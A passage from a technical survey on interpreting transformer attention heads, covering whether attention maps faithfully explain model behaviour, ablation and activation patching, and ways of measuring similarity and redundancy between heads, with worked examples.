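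To study this in a controlled setting, they trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact had its own template. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94 percent with the original wording and 93 percent when antonyms reversed the meaning. With the original wording of a template from another subject area, it scored only 40 percent. With random words in the right template, it scored 13 percent, so the Paris example overstates how well the model can answer from the template alone. Still, the antonym result shows that the model relied little on the prompt's meaning.

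Ranking words by attention would probably not reveal this shortcut, because *Paris* would rank high whether the model used the template or the question's meaning. Changing the template while keeping the meaning is a more direct test and doesn't require attention maps.

### Two checks from outside grammar

Studies in other fields have read attention maps in the same way, sometimes with stronger controls. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined transformers that take a cell's gene activity as input. Biologists had hoped that attention between two genes would show which one regulates the other. Kendiukhov tested whether attention could predict which genes change when an experimenter suppresses another gene. He scored the predictions by the chance that a gene that changed would rank above one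 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

In a model called Geneformer, attention scored 0.704, almost the same as the correlation between the two genes' activity, which scored 0.703. How much each gene's activity varies, a measure that ignores pairs, scored 0.881. Adding attention to such single-gene measures did not improve them. In another cell type, attention beat correlation, but single-gene variation still beat both. The equivalent for grammar would be a head that seems to link verbs to objects but predicts the links less well than word frequency does.

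Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their maps matched known regulatory links. Switching off the top 50 caused no significant drop in the score, but switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly, to 0.697. The heads with the best-matching maps therefore mattered less for these predictions than heads chosen at random.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined a similar ranking in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Researchers find its "visual heads" by measuring how much each head attends to the part of an image that a question is about. When Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads on two random halves of the same data, at least 96 of the top 100 were the same. When they instead measured attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question or the last token of the prompt, typically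 only 49 stayed the same.

They then forced each set of heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the model's answer followed. No set did significantly better than random sets of heads from the same layers. The random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, where 0 means no influence, so comparing with just one of them, as earlier studies did, could have supported almost any conclusion.

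Blocking the heads' attention to the image gave clearer results. Blocking two sets of heads, both found by measuring attention from the words of questions such as *Find the truck*, lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the image showed the answer than when it did not. Each of these sets had a larger effect than all 250 random sets it was compared with. None of the sets found by measuring attention from the last token of the prompt did better than its random controls. Researchers studying grammar face a similar choice when they decide which direction of a link to score, and the two directions may lead them to different heads.

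## Whether the model uses what the map shows

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes what the model computes. A map in which *cats* attends strongly to *chase* is a plausible explanation of how a model handles direct objects. It is faithful only if the model's output depends on that attention. The map cannot show whether it does, because it leaves out the vectors that the attention weights multiply and what later layers do with the result.

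### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output is a sum with one term per token, and each term is an attention weight times a vector. With the output matrix moved inside the sum, the formula is

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_jW_O)$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each whole term, $\alpha_{ij}\|v_jW_O\|$, instead of the weight alone. For the row of *cats* in *dogs chase cats*, with the values and output matrix used earlier, this gives:

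| Token | Attention weight | Vector $v_jW_O$ | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.245 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| chase | 0.665 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| cats | 0.090 | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 2.45 | 0.22 |

*Chase* contributes most here by both measures. If its vector were a tenth as long, its term would shrink to 0.13, the smallest of the three, but the map would not change.

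Kobayashi and colleagues computed both measures in BERT-base, on the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used. Within a typical head, the vector lengths had a standard deviation of 22 percent of their mean. The two measures differed most at the separator, which receives very large weights but has short vectors. Across all heads, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, so the short vectors largely cancel the large weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' view that attention to the separator is a way of doing nothing.

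For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was only −0.06, which is reassuring for grammar tests because they ignore the separator anyway. But rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated. At the same attention weight, a head therefore tends to take less from *the* than from *cats*, so a map exaggerates how much heads take from function words.

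The measure also helped trace English words back to their German sources in a translation model. Researchers had chosen the German word with the largest attention weight for each English word, but the results were noisy. Choosing the word with the largest term instead gave matches closer to those made by people.

Length still doesn't measure direction. Two long terms can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a term may point in a direction that later layers don't use. HeadVis's attributions partly fill this gap by identifying what a head writes, but they don't show whether the model's output depends on it.

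### Different weights with the same output

Even with the vectors known, the weights may not be the only ones that produce a given output. Suppose a head of size 2 reads *dogs chase small cats*, and consider two possible rows for *cats*:

| Token | Value | Row A | Row B | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| chase | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| small | (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
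| cats | (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum of values | | (0.40, 0.50) | (0.40, 0.50) | (0.40, 0.50) |

The values of *dogs* and *chase* add up to the same vector as the values of *small* and *cats*. Lowering the attention weights on *dogs* and *chase* by 0.25 each and raising those on *small* and *cats* by 0.25 each therefore doesn't change the output. But the most-attended-word test links *cats* to its verb in row A and to its adjective in row B.

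Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, in long texts, different attention weights can always give the same output. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of $s$ entries, keeping the output fixed puts $s$ conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at 1 adds another. The weights can therefore change in at least $n-s-1$ independent directions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. The steps have to be very small, though, if nearly all the attention is on one token.

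The example has four tokens and a head size of 2, which leaves one free direction. BERT's heads have size 64, so the weights are never unique in a text of 66 tokens or more, and a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions. Most sentences are much shorter than 66 tokens, so the theorem has little bearing on tests that give a model one sentence at a time. It matters more for current models, which process thousands of tokens with heads of size about 128.

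Brunner and colleagues also defined effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. It subtracts the projection of each row of weights onto the left null space of the matrix whose rows are $v_jW_O$. Rows A and B have the same effective attention, shown in the last column. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for passages of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as passages grew longer. The middle-layer peak of attention on the separator disappeared in effective attention.

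Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, which makes them hard to interpret. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version in which the weights in each row are non-negative and add up to 1. In the example, effective attention also favours *cats*, which has the smallest weight in row A, so it works better as a check for irrelevant attention than as a corrected map.

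Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the argument. A head cannot produce every table of weights, because it computes its scores from queries and keys with only $d_k$ entries each. This limits the table of scores to rank at most $d_k$, and some of Brunner and colleagues' alternatives may exceed that limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are closer to unique than the theorem suggests, though still not reliably unique.

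This undermines an explanation that depends on *chase* receiving more weight than *small*, since later layers would have received the same vector even if it had not. It doesn't cast doubt on which weights the model computed.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about faithfulness concerned text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models that start with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, carries a running memory, and produces a vector for every word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer makes a prediction from the average. People commonly highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

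Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation was only 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and the effect of deleting each word. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the mismatch by mixing information from other words into each word's vector before the attention layer used it.

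Different weights should also give different predictions. To test this, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in trained models and kept everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on *waste* and the alternative weights were highest on *was*, but the prediction was the same. They found very different alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words decide a positive case and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

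Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. One of their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, with a final attention layer that weighted whole sentences. Removing the largest weight changed the predicted topic for 9.2 percent of the texts, and removing a random weight changed it for 1.8 percent. For about 90 percent of the texts, neither removal changed the topic.

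Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the largest weights first should change the decision with the fewest removals. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as ranking by attention did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

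Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set these by hand, separately for each text, and a trained model might never produce them. The average IMDb review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that many weightings give the same answer.

In their own tests, they first trained the classifiers with equal weights on all words. On one news dataset, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, from 0.964 to 0.960. That task hardly needs attention, so it is a poor test of whether attention explains the model's predictions. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random seeds and found that, for negative diabetes cases, the weights varied widely between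 seeds even without an adversary.

Next, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. This partly worked. On IMDb, one of these models scored 0.906, about the same as the original, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. The differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had obtained by hand.

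Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave them to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation, with these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
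| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. Except on anemia, the adversary's weights are much worse. This is good evidence against the view that attention weights are arbitrary, but a word can be informative about the task without being the reason for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this point too. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, and that the adversaries should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation.

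The task also affects how easily an adversary succeeds. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that on question answering and on judging whether one sentence implies another, the same training method failed to produce different attention.

Later summaries have oversimplified this dispute. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that Serrano and Smith found that removing low-attention words sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". Serrano and Smith reported only that removing a random weight occasionally changed a decision when removing the largest weight did not, as in 1.3 percent of the Yahoo texts. Kadem and Zheng also credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving the dispute by separating plausible from faithful explanations. But Wiegreffe and Pinter took that distinction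 from earlier work and concluded that the answer depends on which kind of explanation one wants.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The three 2019 papers tested attention layers that came just before the output. None of them tested the heads of a transformer, most of which are many layers away from the output.

The problem of mixed vectors also applies here. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input word contributes to each vector in BERT. They found that a word's contribution to its own vector shrinks with every layer, although it usually remains the largest single contribution.

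The result about alternative weights carries over less well to transformers. Changing one head's weights changes the input to every later layer, so an alternative that works in a classifier's last step might not work in a transformer. Unlike the news classifiers, a transformer also needs attention, because nothing else in it moves information between words, though a single head among hundreds may still be unnecessary.

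Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test would be useful for single heads. Suppose a head seems to link objects to verbs. Giving it equal weights on all words, while keeping its values, removes the pattern but not the head. If the model still does just as well, it doesn't need the pattern in that head's map, though it may still need the head.

### Nested brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a language simple enough that they could prove which attention patterns can handle it. They used a Dyck language with limited nesting depth. Its strings are correctly nested brackets of several types, so [()] is valid and ([)] is not. The model reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. After [() it may open a new bracket or close the square one, but not close a round one.

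To get this right, the model has to identify the latest unmatched opening bracket, however many matched pairs have come in between. This resembles finding the subject of a verb across an intervening clause. The textbook method is to add each opening bracket to a stack and remove it when its closing bracket appears. A head could imitate the stack by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that did.

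Wen and colleagues proved that this pattern is unnecessary. They considered transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $u$ be a bracket's contribution to the second layer's attention output, which is its value, after subtracting the mean of its entries, times the exponential of its attention score. A model that predicts optimally for strings of every length must satisfy

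$$u(\text{opening bracket})+u(\text{matching closing bracket})=0$$

A matched pair of brackets does not affect what can come next, so its net contribution to the vector should be zero. If it were not, inserting the same pair enough times would make that contribution outweigh everything else in the vector, including the type of the unmatched bracket, and the model would fail on long strings.

This balance condition restricts the attention scores very little. It requires the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Wen and colleagues showed that the condition is also sufficient, given suitable vectors from the first layer and a large enough feedforward network.

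Even a model that attends equally to everything can meet the condition. Suppose an opening square bracket at depth 1 has value $a$, an opening round bracket at depth 2 has value $b$, and their closing brackets have values $-a$ and $-b$. After `[()`, the values add up to $a+b-b=a$. The feedforward network maps $a$ to a prediction that allows the square bracket to close. The model also needs a start token, because otherwise a string and the same string written twice would have the same average. The model's attention map shows no structure, and the values and the feedforward network contain all the information about nesting.

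Real training doesn't produce perfectly optimal models, so Wen and colleagues proved a second theorem for models that are nearly optimal on strings of length $N$. In these models, the contribution left by a matched pair must be small compared with the rest of the attention output, with a limit proportional to $1/N$. A third theorem concerns reading weight matrices one at a time. Deleting individual weights from a large enough random transformer can very probably produce a close copy of any given smaller one. Two models that do entirely different things can therefore share one of their matrices.

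Training could still favour the stack pattern, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of two bracket types, up to four levels deep and shorter than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most did not show this pattern in their attention. The researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between the trained models' attention maps for one string. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, almost as large as the 2.85 for completely random maps.

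The attention maps also gave little indication of which models would be accurate on longer strings. Wen and colleagues tested models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets and found that those that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. Checking this condition requires the values as well as the attention weights. The researchers improved both balance and accuracy by adding a term to the training loss that penalised changes in the predictions when matched pairs were placed at the start of a string.

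For natural language, the result mostly weakens negative findings. A model with no head that links verbs to subjects may still handle agreement well, with the grammar spread over values and feedforward networks. This may partly explain why RoBERTa's heads match dependency relations less well than BERT's, although RoBERTa is better at grammar. The result weakens positive findings less, since a random map would not identify 87 percent of direct objects. But the pattern might be one of many that would have worked, and another training run might not produce it.

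Brackets are far simpler than English, and these models had only one head per layer. How much the maps vary also depends on the architecture, since one restricted design produced much more uniform maps, with an average difference of 0.24. Wen and colleagues note that their result does not count against research tracing how the parts of a particular model work together.

### Switching heads off and swapping their outputs

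The simplest way to switch a head off is zero ablation, which sets its output to zero. Given *The dog near the trees*, for example, the researcher checks how much less the model favors *barks* over *bark* when the head is off.

The head may never output zero, though. Suppose it adds about 3 to some entry of the vector for every text, and only 0.1 of this depends on whether the subject is singular. Later layers were trained with the 3 present, so removing it could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to agreement. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many texts. This keeps the 3 and removes only the part that varies, so it comes closer to testing whether the model uses the head's information about the subject.

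Activation patching, or swapping activations, is more specific still. The researcher runs the model on *The dogs near the trees*, saves the head's output, and inserts it while the model processes *The dog near the trees*. If the model's preference moves from *barks* to *bark*, the head carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. General disruption is a less likely explanation because the two sentences differ only in the number of the subject. Testing every head this way takes many runs in a model with thousands of heads, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effects from gradients.

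A small effect from removing a head is harder to interpret than a large one. If two heads both copy the subject's number to the verb's position, and either copy is enough, both will seem unused when removed one at a time, even though removing both destroys agreement. Later heads may also respond to the altered vectors and make up for the loss. Kadem and Zheng add that because layer normalisation rescales each token's vector, removing one component changes the scale of what the others contribute.

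Removing heads in groups can reveal such backups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. BERT-base's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and backups may involve more than two heads. Rivière and Trott suspected such backups in the larger Pythia model.

A large effect from removing a head can also mislead. The head may have been useful early in training and become so entangled with the rest of the model that removing it does damage, even though the model could have learned to do without it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* compares such a head to the human tailbone.

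### Changing syntactic attention during training

For this reason, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened while the model was learning. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, they trained BERT-base with an extra term in the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BERT}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\Big(\max_h \alpha^h_{ij}+\max_h \alpha^h_{ji}\Big)$$

The sum covers all pairs of words linked by a dependency relation, and each maximum is over all heads in the model. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and BLiMP is the test of grammatical sentence pairs, on which guessing scores 0.50.

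| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered grammatical accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67 and removed the sharp rise in BLiMP scores that normally follows the appearance of syntactic heads. This is stronger evidence that the pattern matters than reading a trained model's maps can provide. But the drop is modest, so a model can learn a good deal of grammar in other ways.

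Encouraging the pattern did not improve grammar and made the model much worse at everything else. Among 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds without this encouragement, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how well the heads matched dependency relations and BLiMP accuracy. Syntactic attention seems to help only up to some level, so it would be a mistake to rank models by how grammatical their maps look.

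Briefly suppressing syntactic attention at the start of training slightly improved the loss, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with some other strategy, which appears after about 6,000 steps if syntactic attention is suppressed. Lifting the penalty before that point let the syntactic heads form as usual or faster. Lifting it much later largely prevented them from forming, and lifting it while the other strategy was appearing produced the worst models.

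The penalty may also have affected more than grammar, because grammatically linked words are often neighbours, and penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something closely associated with syntactic attention could be responsible for the results. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help separate the two explanations.

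### Heads that resemble brain responses

A head can also look meaningful because it resembles something measured in people. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters use such heads to complete abstract patterns. After a sequence of the form AAABAAA, for example, the next item should be B. People had done the task with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains, and the models did it with words or symbols.

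To score a head's resemblance to the brain, Pinier and colleagues measured how much the head's outputs differed between each pair of eight patterns. They did the same for brain responses at the front of the scalp and correlated the two sets of differences. They also gave each head a patching score. They scrambled part of the prompt to remove the pattern, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

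The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03 in Llama-3.1-70B and an average of 0.017 over all the models. Pinier and colleagues then switched off heads in the order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with that from switching off the same number of random heads. Removing the heads with the highest patching scores lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, with 12.5 percent of heads removed. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered it by up to 12.8 points more than random removal, with 24.5 percent removed.

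Unsurprisingly, heads chosen for their effect on the answer have the larger effect, so the comparison with random heads is more informative. Removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. However, the random heads did not come from the same layers, so some of the difference could be due to depth. Other heads may also have compensated for those removed.

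Many of the brain-like heads fell into two groups. Repetition heads attended to repeated symbols, and removing them reduced performance moderately. Novelty heads attended to the symbol that occurred only once, which is also where people tended to look, but removing them was less harmful on average than removing random heads. Removing 800 novelty heads lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 random heads gave a median score below 50 percent.

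In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the right answer. A map of a head attending mostly to that symbol would therefore appear to show the model finding the answer. The heads with the highest patching scores also attended to that symbol in those five patterns, so the maps did not show which heads produced the answer and which the model could do without.

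## Measuring how alike two heads are

A model may have more heads than it needs if some of them do the same work. Researchers look for duplicates by comparing heads' attention maps, weights or outputs, or by switching off two heads at once. These methods often give different results, because two heads can attend to the same words but produce different outputs, or vice versa.

### Comparing maps

To compare two heads, Clark and colleagues took the rows $p$ and $q$ that the heads produce for the same token and calculated their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each row is from the average of the two, $m=(p+q)/2$:

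$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\frac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

Identical rows score 0, and rows with no overlap score ln 2, or about 0.69. The distance between the two heads is the sum of the scores for every token in the data.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, used total variation instead. This is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one row into the other. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two heads' maps of a text with $n$ tokens, the similarity is

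$$1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac12\sum_j|\alpha_{ij}-\beta_{ij}|$$

Another option is to flatten each map into one long vector and take the cosine between the two vectors:

$$\cos(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\beta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}^2}}$$

With any of these measures, two heads can look alike just because they share an attention sink. Suppose their rows for some token are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), where the first entry is the weight on the sink. Apart from the sink, the heads attend to different words.

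| Measure | Whole rows | Sink dropped, rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine (1 means identical) | 0.94 | 0 |
| Total variation similarity (1 means identical) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 means identical) | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The cosine is the most misleading measure here because it multiplies weights together, so the largest ones dominate. Dropping the sink can also mislead. If a head gives 97 percent of its attention to the sink, rescaling scales the remaining 3 percent up to 100, and two mostly idle heads may look completely different. Reporting the similarity with and without the sink, along with the sink's share of attention, is safer.

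In a decoder, the cosine also depends on the length of the text, because every map has the same first row. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one, their maps agree only in the first row, so the cosine is $1/n$, which is 0.2 for a text of 5 tokens and 0.02 for a text of 50.

Clark and colleagues measured the distances between all 144 heads of BERT-base and plotted the heads on a plane, with similar heads close together. Heads from the same layer tended to be neighbours, and several clusters matched behaviours they had already described. The similarity between heads surprised them somewhat, because earlier work had improved translation models by training heads to differ. They suggested that dropout might be responsible, because randomly setting some attention weights to zero during training could encourage a model to learn spare heads.

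Sinks may explain part of the clustering by layer. BERT's early layers attend heavily to the marker at the start of the text, its middle layers to the separators, and its last layers to full stops and commas, so heads in the same layer tend to share a sink. Clark and colleagues include these tokens when they measure the distance between heads, so a shared sink can make two heads look more alike.

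Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared heads in different layers. They averaged the similarity of each pair of heads over 10,000 passages, then kept each head's best match in the other layer. Neighbouring layers were the most alike. In a BERT with 24 layers of 16 heads, the best-matched head in a layer typically scored about 0.8 against the layer before, and the worst-matched scored below 0.5. Roughly three quarters of the heads scored about 0.6 or higher. They concluded that most heads compute attention similar to that of the previous layer.

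A score of 0.6 can overstate how alike two heads are. Two heads would score 0.6 if each gave 60 percent of its attention to a separator and the rest to different words. This matters for BERT because its middle layers give most of their attention to separators.

The similarity does come from training, though. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that two heads with random weights should produce very different attention scores. They also trained one six-layer model on Wikipedia and another on random data. The Wikipedia model's layers were more alike, whichever kind of text they used for the comparison. Sinks could still explain the similarity, since they also develop during training.

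### Comparing weights

Attention maps change with the text, which is a reason to compare the weights that produce them instead. But comparing two heads' query matrices and then their key matrices can fail, as *Multi-Head Attention* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2020) explains.

In the example of *dogs chase cats*, the query for *cats* was (1, 1, 0, 2), the key for *chase* was (0, 2, 0, 1), and their product was 4. Another head could use the same numbers in a different order, with the query (0, 2, 1, 1) and the key (0, 1, 0, 2), and the product would still be 4. If all its queries and keys are the first head's in this new order, the two heads produce identical maps on every text, although their query and key matrices look different.

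The same is true of any rotation $R$, because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix:

$$(W_QR)(W_KR)^\top=W_QRR^\top W_K^\top=W_QW_K^\top$$

Attention scores depend only on the product $W_QW_K^\top$, so this product is the right thing to compare. One can take the cosine between two heads' products, as with flattened maps. Cordonnier and colleagues instead examined how many directions the heads of a layer use together. In BERT-base, individual heads used most of the directions available to them, but when the heads in a layer were combined, about 256 of the 768 possible directions accounted for almost all of the product's size.

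The heads in a layer therefore share many directions, which suggests that the layer could work with fewer query and key parameters. But two heads that share directions are not necessarily duplicates, because they could use the same direction with opposite signs. A feature would then increase attention in one head and decrease it in the other.

Comparing products also leaves out the query bias, a learned constant vector $b_Q$ that BERT adds to every query. This bias adds $b_QW_K^\top x_j^\top$ to the score of token $j$, whichever token is attending, so two BERT heads with the same product can have different maps. A key bias doesn't change the map, because the softmax cancels it. Like maps, the query-key product contains no information about the values.

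### Comparing outputs

To see how different the outputs behind identical maps can be, suppose two heads both give *dogs*, *chase* and *cats* the weights 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090 in the row for *cats*, but have different value matrices:

| | dogs | chase | cats | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values in head A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.335, 0.755) |
| Values in head B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−0.755, 0.335) |

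If the output matrices copy these sums unchanged into the residual stream, the two outputs have a cosine of 0 even though the two maps have a cosine of 1. Conversely, the two possible rows for *cats* in *dogs chase small cats* gave exactly the same output but have a cosine of only 0.62.

The cosine similarity between two heads' outputs is meaningful only after the output matrix $W_O$ has been applied. Rotating all of a head's value vectors and reversing the rotation in $W_O$ leaves its final output unchanged, so two heads with the same final output can appear unrelated when compared before $W_O$.

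Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing relationships between tokens. For each head, it builds a table of how similar the outputs for every pair of tokens are, and centres the table by subtracting row and column averages. If the resulting tables are $K$ and $L$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA ignores rotations and overall scale, which makes it useful for comparing separately trained models, whose coordinates don't correspond. Within one model, it can be misleading. If head B's values are head A's values rotated by 90 degrees, the two heads have a CKA of 1, but later layers receive different vectors from them, so replacing one head with the other would change what the model computes.

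### How heads can be both redundant and diverse

The heads in BERT's last layer look largely redundant when compared by their attention maps, but diverse when compared by their outputs. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, found that nearly all these heads have similar maps, with vertical stripes at full stops and commas. They then calculated the dot product of every pair of a head's outputs for a text of 128 tokens. The resulting tables, which resemble the ones CKA uses before centring, differed from head to head. One head gave similar outputs to repeated words across the whole text, such as distant occurrences of *airport*. Others mostly linked nearby words, and each head tended to centre on a different word.

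The Reuse Transformer, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues based on their findings, uses this difference. Some of its heads copy their maps from the previous layer instead of computing them, but every head keeps its own value matrix. These models matched or outperformed standard transformers on translation, language understanding and image classification. This is good evidence that a model can do without many separately computed maps, but not that it can do without the heads, since they still produce their own outputs.

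Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions by reporting different pairs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compare all layers and show the most similar pair of heads for each pair of layers. *HydraHead* instead emphasises the least similar pair. It compares head outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers of 16 heads, and reports that most layers contain at least one pair with a cosine near zero. It concludes from this and the wide range of the other cosines that the heads in a layer are not redundant copies.

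But each layer has 120 pairs of heads, and one dissimilar pair doesn't rule out duplicates among the others. *HydraHead* also defines a head's output before $W_O$, and if its cosines use that definition, some of the low values may only reflect different coordinates. Its other test avoids this problem by converting what each head writes into a next-token prediction. In the middle and later layers, the 16 heads favoured many different tokens.

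### Testing whether two heads cover for each other

If similarity helps identify unnecessary heads, removing a head should reduce accuracy less when the heads look alike. Yun and Ro (2024) examined this in *SHViT* using DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier with 12 layers of 3 heads each. For each layer, they measured the average cosine similarity between the heads' maps and the accuracy lost by removing the least important head. In layer 3, where similarity was lowest at 0.18, accuracy fell by 1.51 percentage points. In layer 12, where similarity was 0.91, it fell by 0.26 points. The correlation between similarity and accuracy loss across all 12 layers, calculated from their figures, is −0.56.

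Similarity is therefore a moderate guide here to which heads can be removed. The head whose removal lost the fewest points, 0.11, was in layer 6, although the cosine there was only 0.48. Yun and Ro also retrained the model with 6 heads instead of 3. In the last five layers, the average cosine fell from 0.78 to 0.65, but removing the least important head lost only 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.60 before. The loss was probably smaller because each head was half the size.

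These tests remove one head at a time, so they can miss heads that back each other up. To detect such backups, one can switch off each head alone and then both together. If the losses are $D_A$, $D_B$ and $D_{AB}$, the quantity of interest is

$$S=D_{AB}-D_A-D_B$$

Here are three possible results, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Relationship | $D_A$ | $D_B$ | $D_{AB}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
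| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| The heads do unrelated work | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| The task needs both heads | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

A positive $S$ indicates that one head backs up the other. $S$ can be negative when one head passes on what the other writes, because removing either head breaks the same process.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined this test with a similarity measure. They studied a small transformer that identifies which jets (sprays of particles from collisions) came from a top quark. They selected six important heads, calculated the cosine between each pair's average outputs over 3,000 jets, and switched off each of the 15 pairs in turn. They measured the loss as the drop in how strongly the model favoured the right answer for top-quark jets.

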